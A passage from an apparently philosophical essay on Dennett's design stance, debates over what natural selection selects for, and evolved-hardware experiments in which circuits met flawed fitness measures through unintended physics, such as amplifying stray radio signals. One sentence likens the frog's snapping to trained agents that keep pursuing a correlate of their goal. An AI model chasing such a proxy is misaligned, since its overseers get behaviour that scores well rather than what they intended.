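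The larva and the cuckoo chick have what Dennett calls "competence without comprehension". He traces the idea to one of Darwin's opponents, MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is exactly what Darwin discovered, and that Turing discovered something similar about calculation. Computers used to be people who did calculations by hand. They knew what arithmetic was, but Turing saw that they did not need to. Each step depended only on the symbols in front of them and their current state, so a machine that knew nothing about arithmetic could do the same work.

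Dennett argues that comprehension comes in degrees. The more competent a thing is, the less convincing it is to insist that it understands nothing, and he sees no principled answer to how much one must know to understand a concept. A cuckoo chick clearly doesn't understand why it does what it does, and an inventor with a patent clearly does, but many animals and young children fall somewhere in between.

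Dennett kept the idea in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which also discusses free-floating rationales in human communication. According to a critical review in Public Discourse, Dennett holds that natural selection "mindlessly" uncovers "reasons without reasoners", and that it is not an agent with purposes and was not itself designed.

### Hidden breeders and Martian biologists

If the same reason can be free-floating in one case and represented in another, could anyone tell which it was by examining the product? In 1990 Dennett imagined a world in which far-sighted breeders had interfered with evolution for ages, and not just in domestic animals. Like car engineers, they had formulated reasons for their designs and acted on them. Could biologists in that world distinguish these designs from the work of natural selection alone?

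Biologists could tell that breeders had shaped an organism if the breeders had left instructions or a signature. Dennett reports that NovaGene, a biotechnology company in Houston, adopted a policy of signing its products by writing its name in their unused DNA, using the one-letter abbreviations for amino acids. No standard amino acid is abbreviated O, so the closest the company could get was NQVAGENE. Breeders who wanted to hide their role would leave no such signature.

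Biologists might instead look for designs that natural selection could not have reached. Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot favor a worse design because it will lead to a better one. A breeder can look after inferior animals until they produce the desired offspring, so a feature that could only have evolved through harmful intermediate stages would suggest a breeder. But the feature might also have arisen in one lucky leap, and Dennett asks how improbable such a leap must be before we prefer the breeder hypothesis.

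He then supposes that biologists on Mars receive four animals from Earth (a hen, a Pekingese, a swallow and a cheetah) and have to say which show signs of artificial selection.

| Animal | What the Martians might notice | What they might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Laying hen | It does not look after its eggs properly. | Breeders shaped it, which is correct. |
| Pekingese | It could hardly fend for itself in a demanding environment. | Breeders shaped it, which is correct. |
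| Barn swallow | It likes to nest in structures that carpenters built. | It is some sort of pet, which is wrong. |
| Cheetah | It has the features of a wild animal. | It is wild, which is correct, though greyhounds may have the same features because breeders encouraged them. |

Dennett concludes that there may be no foolproof marks that separate natural from artificial selection. He admits that his examples only suggest this, although every biologist he asked agreed. The conclusion is plausible, but it concerns only conclusive evidence. The Martians could be right about three of the four animals, so the evidence is still worth something. Even the hen's dependence on incubators does not prove a breeder's intention, since leafcutter ants grow a fungus that depends on them for its survival, and no ant planned to breed it.

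Dennett knew that creationists might welcome an admission that biology cannot rule out past designers. He replied that the theory of natural selection could never prove exactly what happened. It shows how organisms could have arisen without a designer, and it can also explain how any breeders came to exist. Hidden breeders remain possible, but nothing found on Earth gives us reason to believe in them.

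More important for the design stance, we can confirm what a feature is good for without knowing whether anyone intended it. Biologists have measured how sharp an eagle's sight is and how well an owl hears, for example, and these measurements do not depend on assumptions about history. The same is true of the hen. Martians who took it for a wild bird would wrongly predict that it will hatch its own eggs, but their mistake would be about its environment. On a farm with incubators, hens that don't stop to sit on their eggs can leave more descendants than hens that do. A Martian who knew about the incubators could work this out without knowing what the farmer thinks. The farmer's thoughts would matter for predicting what hens will be like in fifty years, because the farmer may decide to breed for something else.

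### Is natural selection an agent?

Dennett often describes natural selection as though it had a mind. In 1983 he asked who had recognised the point of the broken-wing display if no bird had, and answered that Mother Nature had, "That is to say: nobody." In 1990 he recommended taking the intentional stance towards natural selection to find the reasons for organisms' features. *Natural Selection According to Darwin* points out that Darwin was already regularly describing natural selection as if it were an intelligent agent in *Origin of Species*, "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation.

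Dennett thinks this works because we see only the successes. Evolution may have tried all the stupid moves as well as the clever ones, but the stupid ones disappeared. When we ask why the survivors succeeded, we find reasons that natural selection seems to have recognised. He accepts that biologists could describe everything without talk of reasons, but thinks they would lose sight of patterns that support predictions.

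Christopher von Bülow agrees that a purely physical description would miss these patterns but denies that we need the intentional stance to see them. Suppose we treat Mother Nature as a breeder who wants animals that reproduce well. We would then say she believes that good eyesight helps one population survive, and that another population, which lives in dark caves, should spend its resources on something other than eyes. Such a belief could be false if, by chance, lightning struck all the animals with good eyesight, but chance is very unlikely to favour the worse variant in a large population over many generations. He concludes that we never have to say Mother Nature chose a feature because she mistakenly thought it was better, and can simply say that it was better.

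A mistaken belief can help explain a flaw when the designer is a person, as with the website that asks Danish customers for their state. In natural selection, a harmful feature may spread by accident, but then the accident explains the feature, and attributing a false belief would add nothing to that explanation.

Von Bülow also rejects the design stance towards natural selection itself. No one can infer one part of natural selection from another the way an archaeologist can infer the shape of a hammer's missing handle from its head, knowing that the two had to fit together. Von Bülow therefore proposes a simpler "selection stance", which lies between the physical stance and the design stance. Someone who takes it treats a process as one that keeps increasing the share of things with some quality, and assumes only that the process makes progress in the long run. In evolution, the quality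 is success at reproducing. The stance would also suit genetic algorithms, or the way rewards and punishments shape an animal's behaviour.

As von Bülow admits, this stance predicts that organisms will become good at reproducing, but not which features will make them good at it. To see why a broken-wing display helps, we have to consider what the predator wants and what it will believe. We therefore still need to take the design stance, and sometimes the intentional stance, toward organisms, but not toward natural selection.

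Von Bülow proposes dropping Mother Nature but keeping the free-floating rationales. He argues that a reason can be real even if nobody has ever appreciated it, as long as some possible agent could. This gives Dennett a better reply to Fodor than his own writings do. If we have to treat natural selection as a rational agent to find design in nature, someone can ask what designed that agent, but this question does not arise if the reasons are only facts about which features help with what.

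It is less clear whether Dennett would want this help. Millikan reports that Dennett takes the intentional stance to be more basic than the design stance, and therefore thinks we always have some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* counts his design stance among the views that treat talk of purposes as useful shorthand for causal descriptions too cumbersome to use. This classification fits his remarks about Mother Nature, but not his comparison of reasons with centres of gravity.

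### What the reasons can predict

In 1993 Dennett replied to the philosophers Jon Ringen and Jonathan Bennett, who had each tried to separate two ideas that he had linked. Ringen argued that biologists can say what a feature was selected for without asking what Mother Nature had in mind. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argued that we can say what an animal believes without knowing how it evolved.

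Bennett imagines an animal that catches flies but sometimes swallows a piece of windblown bark. The animal might wrongly believe that the bark is a fly, or correctly believe that it is catching something small and dark. Dennett would decide between these by asking why the behaviour evolved. If it evolved because it usually brought in flies, we have grounds to say that the animal made a mistake. Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways and ignores every other opportunity to eat bark, then it wants flies. People had, after all, attributed beliefs for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. This is a good objection to the claim that beliefs depend on evolutionary history, but not to free-floating rationales.

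Bennett in fact uses them differently. Suppose we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming and climbing, and there is now food that it can reach only by digging. Digging is a different movement, and the smell that signals the food may also be new to us. Bennett offers two answers to why the animal's past success should lead us to expect it to dig. The animal may have inherited many separate mechanisms that survived in its ancestors because they brought in food, in which case it is no coincidence that they all do so. Or it may have learned from experience how to get food in different situations. Either would entitle us to expect more behaviour that serves the same purpose. Dennett agreed in his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), and said that he could not yet see how this differed from his own view.

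Dennett reports that Ringen wanted him to choose between reducing purposes to the mechanism of natural selection and accepting them as real and irreducible. Something with a real purpose would, as a matter of principle, respond appropriately to new circumstances. Natural selection does not, because it can only filter the variants that happen to turn up. Dennett accepted this but thought it was also true of engineers, to a lesser degree. Some adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and even brilliant ones may miss a solution that seems obvious afterwards. He refused to choose because he thought nothing, human or otherwise, fully meets the standard for real purpose.

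Dennett also doubted that biologists can work out what a feature was selected for without interpretation, because real cases are hard to identify in practice. Biologists may need interpretation to discover the reasons, but that does not show that the reasons depend on it. On this point, von Bülow's analysis supports Ringen.

Dennett's argument about prediction is stronger than Ringen's. Ringen held that principles of good design predict that snails castrated by a parasitic worm will evolve the best response. Dennett replied that these principles predict only that the snails will evolve it or they won't. If they don't, they may die out, and the parasite with them, or the two species may settle into a fairly stable cycle of exploitation. A defence would benefit the snails equally in all of these cases, but they can evolve one only if suitable variants appear in time.

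## What selection selects for, and when a good design may be assumed

Even when a useful feature evolves, only some of its effects explain its success. Every heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, so the two effects become equally common as hearts spread through a population. Biologists nevertheless hold that hearts are for pumping. If natural selection could not favour one of these effects over the other, the heart would have no free-floating rationale, and the design stance would have no basis in biology.

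### Small green balls

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) discusses a toy he first described in 1984. It contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Disks divide the toy into levels, and the holes in the disks get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls settle in the middle and only the green balls reach the bottom.

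There was selection *of* green balls, because the balls that got through were green, but selection *for* small size, because they got through by being small. A small red ball would have reached the bottom, and a large green one would not have. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) defines the two terms for living things. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. There is selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

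The toy could also be said to select for being large, if the aim is to stay at the top. Sober agrees that someone has to stipulate what counts as winning, but on either stipulation size affects the result and colour does not. In natural selection, nobody has to stipulate this, because winning is surviving and reproducing.

Traits without benefit can spread in several ways. One gene may have two effects, only one of them helpful (pleiotropy). A useless or harmful gene may also lie close to a helpful one on the same chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both (genetic hitchhiking).

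### Flies, food or dots?

A frog flicks out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past. We can suppose that where frogs evolved, such things were nearly always flies, and flies were food. Ancestral frogs that snapped at small dark moving things were therefore usually also snapping at flies and at food. Was the frog's visual system selected to detect small dark moving things, flies, or food?

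This case is harder than that of the toy, where colour did nothing. Here the moving dot sets off the tongue, the fly enters the frog's mouth and the food keeps the frog alive. The answers also lead to different predictions outside the pond. A working dot detector will respond to lead pellets flicked past the frog, but a working fly detector will not. A frog surrounded by dead flies that never move would starve if it had a dot detector but survive if it had a food detector.

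In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor uses the frog to show that whether a mechanism was "selected for" something depends on how we describe that thing. A mechanism selected for catching flies is not thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if the flies and the ambient black nuisances are exactly the same things. Philosophers call such phrases intensional. "Believes that" is also intensional, since Bob may believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus.

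Millikan rules out dots by following the causes from a successful flick of the tongue to the next generation of frogs. Once the tongue has hit its target, it makes no difference that the target was dark. A pale fly would have fed the frog just as well, and a speck of soot would not have fed it. Millikan does not think the same method can decide between a fly, nutrition and some particular protein, because each can be part of a correct explanation of why the flick helped.

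This is a good account of what the frog's response is for, but not of what triggers it. Someone who knew only that the frog was selected to catch food would wrongly expect it to ignore the pellets. To predict the frog's response correctly, one has to know how it finds food, just as one has to know how a smoke alarm works to predict that a steamy shower may set it off.

### Can a mindless process select for anything?

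Fodor thought that the problem went much deeper than frogs. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, argued that the theory of natural selection cannot distinguish a trait that causes success from one that always accompanies it. Sober reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. If there was selection for pumping blood but not for thumping, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true. For example, silent hearts that pumped would still have spread, and noisy hearts that did not pump would not have.
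2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with something in mind, or if there are laws about which traits are selected for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on the rest of the creature and on its surroundings.

It follows that when two traits always occur together, there is never selection for one but not the other. The argument does not apply to breeders, because they have minds and we can ask them which trait they wanted.

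Several critics took Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini to be denying that there is any fact about which trait causes success. The two replied that this view would be "preposterous". If whisky with ice makes someone tipsy, we can find out which ingredient was responsible by leaving out each in turn. Scientists can do the same with two linked traits, but natural selection cannot run experiments. According to Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, it responds only to the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for both traits.

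Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, imagines a species that comes in two outer colours, each paired with a particular colour of some unseen internal part. A predator spots an animal because its outer colour stands out, and eats it. The inner colour had nothing to do with the death. The same can be true of a thousand such deaths, and if the colours are heritable, the better camouflaged animals will become more common. This is enough for there to be selection for an outer colour. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a mistake to ask how selection could "see" which colour mattered, because selection consists only of these lives and deaths.

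Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that if the traits selected for are by definition the ones that cause success, then causing success cannot explain why a trait was selected for, any more than being a bachelor can explain why John is unmarried. They are right about that, but biologists mainly want to explain why a trait is common. Hearts are common because they pumped blood, which kept animals alive to have offspring with hearts. This explanation could have turned out to be false, so it is not true by definition.

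Much of the dispute had already taken place in 2007, after Fodor asked in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books) whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their environment. In the magazine's *Letters* (2007), the philosopher Tim Lewens proposed dyeing some bears green. If they did as well as before, this would be evidence that their fur was selected for its warmth and that its whiteness was a by-product. If they did worse, colour would matter, but the test could not show whether the benefit came from being white or from matching the snow, since a green bear is neither. Simon Blackburn, also a philosopher, suggested looking at other animals, such as mountain hares, which change colour with the seasons. Camouflage helps all of these animals, but whiteness helps them only when it hides them.

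Fodor replied that selection did not consider mountain hares when it coloured polar bears, since "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens." This is true, and Lewens and Blackburn can accept it, because an experiment with green dye would reveal a cause that was at work long before anyone thought of the experiment. As Godfrey-Smith puts it, claims about what would have happened summarise what we have learned about causes, and natural selection does not depend on such claims.

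The biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in the same correspondence that we can make some distinctions without being able to make all of them. Suppose that, by accident, all the pale ancestral bears and no others were born on a Thursday. There would still have been no selection for being born on a Thursday, because the day a bear was born did not help it catch prey.

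Fodor's better point, about laws, was that a theory of what traits are selected for should also cover cases that never arose, such as whether purple polar bears would have survived. Sober replies that biologists have many theories of this kind, which they call models. One of them, by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, concerns the ratio of males to females. If a population of 20 males and 10 females mates at random and has 60 offspring, the males have 3 offspring on average and the females have 6, because each offspring has one father and one mother. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent in such a population can expect twice as many grandchildren from a daughter as from a son. Selection will favor producing daughters for as long as females are scarce. The model applies to any species that meets these conditions, including species that have never existed.

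Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubt that laws of evolution could be manageable, because such laws would have to cover interactions at every level from molecules to whole ecologies. More than ten thousand species are said to live in Central Park alone. Sober concedes that little of substance can be said about what all cases of selection for a trait have in common. But we can predict from the design stance without a single law that covers them all. To predict how a purple bear would fare, for example, we need to know about snow, hunting and the eyesight of seals.

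### Local doubts and deeper facts

Looking at what caused a trait to be selected rules out Thursdays and thumping, but doesn't settle whether the frog's tongue is for catching flies or catching food. Millikan accepts that such questions may have no definite answer, and gives other examples. The size and shape of a peacock's tail are a compromise between flying and attracting mates. A species may go through cold and warm periods that favour different forms of the same trait, and end up with a form in between.

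Millikan argues that the indeterminacy in each case is local. We can name the competing purposes of the peacock's tail, and our doubts about the tail give us no reason to doubt what its heart is for. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued for a more radical indeterminacy in language. On his view, a translator who gives one word an unusual meaning can compensate by changing the meanings of others, so two translations of a whole language can conflict and still fit all the evidence. Millikan replies that this depends on how inference connects beliefs and meanings, and that nothing in natural selection resembles inference. Missing evidence does not make the past indefinite either. We may never find out why an extinct animal had a crest, but there may still be a definite answer.

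Dennett takes a different view, which he explains with the coin detector in a vending machine. There is "no deep fact of the matter" about which of the coins it rejects are errors. That depends on the purposes of the people who use the machine. Dennett then challenges anyone who believes in deeper facts about more complicated cases to say what principle applies to them and not to the coin detector. Millikan would answer that a frog has a history of selection, which does not depend on what anyone wants from frogs. (Millikan also complains that Dennett wavers. In a single sentence from 1990 and its footnote, he went from saying that there may be no deeper facts to saying that there are none.)

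Dennett and Millikan could both predict that the frog will snap at a pellet. They disagree about whether anything beyond the best available interpretation makes this a mistake. If zookeepers fed only the frogs that snap at pellets for many generations, snapping at a pellet would at first be a mistake and eventually be what the frog's tongue is for, but no particular generation would mark the change. Dennett could treat this as evidence that there was never a fact beyond the best interpretation. Millikan regards indeterminacy during such a transition as temporary and uninteresting, and expects the trait to be selected for both the old purpose and the new one for a while. The example fits Dennett's view but does not refute Millikan's, because a purpose can change gradually and still be clear before and after the change.

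### Features that serve no purpose

There can be facts about what some traits were selected for even if most traits were not selected for anything. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, describes the claim that most traits were selected for something as adaptationism. An adaptationist holds that if an organism has a trait, there is, or at least tends to be, a selection process that explains it. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked adaptationism in a famous 1979 paper but, as the philosopher Mohan Matthen emphasises in Leiter Reports (2010), they did not reject natural selection.

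Gould and Lewontin's main example came from St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Where arches meet under a dome, they leave roughly triangular spaces, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. (A reader of the London Review of Books objected that these are properly called pendentives.) The builders wanted arches to hold up the dome, and the spaces were unavoidable, though they are so beautifully decorated that they seem to have been made for the decoration. The red colour of blood is a biological spandrel. Haemoglobin carries oxygen and happens to be red, and the colour need not have given any advantage.

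An exaptation is a feature that evolved for one purpose, or for none, and later came to serve another. In the London Review of Books correspondence, the biologist Steven Rose gave the example of feathers, which regulated body temperature before they helped birds to fly. Millikan doubts that this history matters much for deciding what a feature is now for. Once feathers help with flight, selection acts against feathers that are bad for flying, so they acquire the new purpose the same way they acquired the old one.

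Developmental constraints limit which variants can appear at all. As Fodor pointed out, selection did not eliminate winged pigs, because there never were any. A pig with working wings would need a different weight, different muscles and a different metabolism, and natural selection has to work by small changes to existing pigs. Constraints can also affect the layout of useful organs. Coyne and Kitcher mention that our retina lies behind the blood vessels and nerves that supply it because it developed from part of the brain. This developmental history explains the eye's odd layout, but not why animals have eyes.

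Finally, a trait can become common by chance, a process biologists call genetic drift. If a handful of animals reach an island and most of them happen to have pale feet, their descendants may all have pale feet, whether or not pale feet ever helped them. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini quote the biologist Eugene Koonin, who holds that natural selection is not the dominant force shaping genomes.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A spandrel has no purpose to predict from, but it will last as long as the thing that produces it, so blood will stay red while haemoglobin carries the oxygen. A trait that spread by drift is not tied to anything useful and may disappear by chance, just as it spread. Dennett pointed out in his own letter that spandrels cannot replace adaptations altogether, because there must be adaptations that produce them, as arches produce spandrels in a building.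 He added that no reasonable biologist thinks the finely tuned sense organs of animals are spandrels.

### Good design as a working assumption

Gould and Lewontin compared adaptationists to Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. They complained that when one story about a trait's benefits fails, adaptationists simply look for another. Dennett defended the practice in his 1983 paper on animal behaviour, arguing that assuming good design is a method of discovery. The biologist works out what a well-designed animal would do and compares this with what the animal does. A mismatch suggests that the biologist has left something out, such as a drawback, a limit on what the animal can perceive, or a second purpose that the trait serves.

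Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini describe a good test case for Dennett's method. A species of box jellyfish has 24 eyes but no brain to collect the images, and its lenses focus behind the retina, so the images are blurred. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini see no adaptive explanation. Dennett's method is to ask what a blurred image might be good enough for. It would show large objects and leave out small ones, so perhaps the jellyfish uses it to find its way around big obstacles or towards the shade of trees. We would have to give up this suggestion if jellyfish in a tank ignored large dark shapes, or did just as well with their eyes covered.

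The method becomes untestable when the only evidence for the missing factor is the failure it was brought in to explain. Suppose the green polar bears do as well as the white ones, and an adaptationist suggests that white fur is for warmth. We can still test that by measuring how much heat the bears lose. But if white fur turns out not to be warmer either, and the adaptationist insists that whiteness must have some benefit, no observation could count against the claim. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that the theory of natural selection reduces to the banal truth that if a creature flourishes, something about it or its situation must explain why. That charge is fair against an adaptationist who will not name the benefit, but unfair to Fisher's model. No species could refute the model, because it is mathematics, but biologists can check whether a particular species meets the conditions under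 which it predicts selection for producing daughters. Critics have made a similar charge against Bayesian models in psychology.

If, as Dennett's defence holds, a mismatch always means that the biologist left something out, then no mismatch can show that an animal is badly designed, and biologists have not confirmed the assumption of good design itself. The assumption is useful for suggesting hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs its own evidence. Someone who uses the assumption to predict what an unfamiliar animal will do has weaker grounds than someone who has already tested what the relevant trait is for.

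### From "selected for" to "will do"

By Sober's definition, a trait is an adaptation for X if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused X. This definition concerns only the trait's past, so even good evidence that a trait was selected for doing X is not enough to show that it will do X now. The trait may since have decayed or changed its use. To expect it to do X, we need a reason to think that it has kept its form, such as continuing selection for the same effect. The individual in front of us must also have inherited it in working order.

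For a mechanism to keep working in new circumstances, they have to resemble the old ones in the ways it relies on. Millikan points out that we can recognise people by their faces only if their faces differ enough. Identical twins confuse us, and if cloning people became common we would make such mistakes all the time, although nothing would be wrong with our eyes or brains. Similarly, a polar bear's fur was selected for matching its surroundings, but it will not match them on bare rock, because the bear cannot change colour.

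Some new circumstances also make no difference. Our digestive system evolved before french fries and chocolate mousse existed. Millikan says that it was nevertheless designed to digest them, because they are instances of what it was designed to digest. We can confidently predict that it will digest them, since they consist of starch, fat, sugar and other things it has long digested.

The pellets are new to the frog, whose method of catching food depends on small dark moving things being edible. Where those things are inedible, it will keep snapping at them, much as some trained agents keep pursuing a correlate of their goal. If we know what the frog was selected for, we can tell that the snapping will do it no good, but to predict the snapping we have to know what triggers its tongue.

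## Evolved circuits and programs that defied their designers' expectations

Researchers who evolve electronic circuits write the fitness function and know the conditions of every test, whereas biologists have to reconstruct what a frog's ancestors were selected for. The researchers can also take the winning circuit apart. They can therefore check which design-stance predictions hold and which fail when the history of selection is not in doubt.

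### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory. The chip has a 64 × 64 grid of cells, of which Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and can combine two or three incoming signals by a simple logical rule, such as giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1. Eighteen bits set each cell's rule and connections, so a string of 1,800 bits (the genotype) specified a whole circuit.

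The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, voltages that jump between low and high, with frequencies of 1 kHz (a thousand cycles per second) and 10 kHz. Ideally it would output a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor outside the chip, but Thompson provided neither. A cell passes a signal on in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought it would be impossible for such fast parts to measure such a long interval.

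To score a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played it ten half-second tones in random order, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz. An instrument added up the output voltage over each tone. The circuit's fitness was proportional to the difference between the average totals for the two frequencies, regardless of which was larger.

Under this measure, a circuit that merely copies its input to its output should score zero. But the instrument responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so these useless circuits scored above zero and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson fixed this by weighting the two totals with constants that differ by less than 1 per cent. An earlier measure, which registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had also failed. Thompson concluded that the score has to reward very small improvements.

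Thompson used a fairly standard genetic algorithm with a population of 50 strings, except that the best string of each generation survived unchanged. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each of the 49 offspring. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project. An oscilloscope showed how the best circuit's output changed:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
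|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, and still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, and high with rapid glitches for 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct for both tones, without spikes |

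Between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the output reversed, so that high voltage indicated the faster tone. This did not affect the score. One could have predicted from the fitness formula that a successful circuit would give different outputs for the two tones, but not which tone would get the high voltage.

### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson then worked out which cells the final circuit needed. He eliminated about half of the cells and wires by tracing every path that led to the output. Next, a program picked cells at random, held the output of each at a constant 0 or 1, and kept it there if the circuit's performance did not suffer. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes. In the end, 32 cells remained.

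A few of these cells had no path to the output. One was in the top-left corner, and holding it constant caused unwanted pulses, or a short delay when the tone changed. Another, at the bottom right, had two working signals passing through it, but no other cell used the result it produced itself. Holding that result constant still severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

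The chip's makers designed every cell as a logic gate. A gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages so strongly that its output usually settles at one of two extremes, which stand for 0 and 1. Digital designers follow rules that give gates time to settle, but Thompson did not impose them. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit contained several loops that those rules forbid. Its timing relied on a subtle electrical property, possibly stray capacitance, that changed the circuit's internal delays depending on the input frequency.

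An engineer who read the 1,800 bits as a logic diagram would therefore have made wrong predictions. Such a diagram omits stray capacitance and implies that any cell with no path to the output can be ignored. Most of these cells could be, but some affected how the circuit worked. Those cells had acquired a role their makers never intended, like a sad-iron used as a doorstop, and the chip's documentation described only their original role.

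### Other tones, temperatures and parts of the chip

Predicting from the task worked much better. Anyone who knew only what the circuit had been selected to do would have expected it to separate 1 kHz from 10 kHz, and it did so without visible error. Because this prediction comes from the specification rather than the mechanism, it relies on selection having succeeded. It would have been wrong about the best circuit of generation 220. At generation 5,000, a long series of measurements on the chip itself justified it.

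The task gives less guidance about how the circuit would respond to tones not used during evolution. Thompson tested frequencies from about 0.6 to 31 kHz and found that the output was a steady 5 volts at 4.5 kHz and above, and a steady 0 volts at 1.6 kHz and below. In between, it alternated rapidly, spending more time at 0 volts the lower the frequency. One could reasonably guess that the circuit would treat 20 kHz like 10 kHz, but 5 kHz was harder to predict. It is closer to 1 kHz in absolute difference but closer to 10 kHz in ratio, and the fitness formula doesn't determine which comparison is relevant. Testing was needed to find that the circuit treated 5 kHz like 10 kHz.

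During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, then cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Heat raised the frequencies at which the output switched, and cold lowered them. As a result, the hot circuit occasionally dropped to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone, and the cold one occasionally jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. Temperature had these effects because the circuit had no clock and could measure time only by the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays depend on temperature.

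Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The two regions were logically identical, but their delays and capacitances differed slightly. The string that had been fittest in the old region did about 7 per cent worse. Another string in the population immediately came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness, and perfect performance returned after 100 more generations. Someone taking the physical stance would have had reason to expect some loss outside the conditions in which the circuit evolved, but could hardly have calculated how much and would have had to measure it.

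As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. If evolution still succeeded, one could predict the circuit's behavior from its task under all of these conditions. Success was not certain, since no set of tests could include every combination, but Thompson thought a circuit that works generally might be easier to evolve than one that relies on a particular chip.

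### The evolved radio

Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, without using capacitors. Layzell used a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches. Transistors joined at random almost never oscillate, so preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation gave selection nothing to start from. The final fitness function therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a bonus for a steady frequency close to the target.

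Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of 25 kHz. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. On an oscilloscope, their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Copper tracks on the board served as the aerial. The score came from 20 samples taken over 2 thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well. When someone brought a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

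Here people had misread the fitness measure, which was supposed to reward circuits that generate a signal but did not separate them from circuits that receive one. Layzell had foreseen part of the problem, so the bonus applied only above 60 Hz and no circuit could earn it with the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. Someone predicting from the formula, rather than from what its author hoped for, would have expected the winner to give a strong signal near 25 kHz for 2 milliseconds in that laboratory. The radios came close enough to this to score well.

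Even the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings in ways nobody had intended. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. They started again after the computer set up the circuit afresh, whether or not the iron was on, but only if it set the switches in the same order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by up to 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate. In an earlier experiment, circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to 0 volts.

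*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports similar effects in an experiment at Bell Labs, where evolved circuits met their fitness goal by oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency. This can work because readings taken at fixed intervals may not distinguish a fast signal from a slow one. With 4,000 readings per second, a pure 3 kHz tone can look exactly like a 1 kHz tone. The circuits were also sensitive to temperature and to the individual piece of silicon.

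### The 2021 revival

Research like Thompson's depended on knowing what each bit in a chip's configuration does. The manufacturer discontinued the chip Thompson used, and later manufacturers kept their formats secret. The work resumed after programmers reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used 96 of the iCE40's logic blocks, again without a clock.

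The researchers began with an easy task, scoring each circuit by the average change in voltage between one reading and the next. The score rose over 100 generations, with long periods of slow improvement and occasional leaps. They then evolved an oscillator, giving higher scores to circuits that came closer to a target number of pulses per second. The best circuit of the final generation received the maximum score, but its output was mostly high and dipped at irregular intervals. A pulse was counted whenever the voltage rose back past 2 volts, so irregular dips could score as well as a regular wave. When the researchers kept measuring, the frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. They suggest that a one-second test may be too short to enforce regularity, though the density of the chip or the steepness of the scoring formula might also be responsible.

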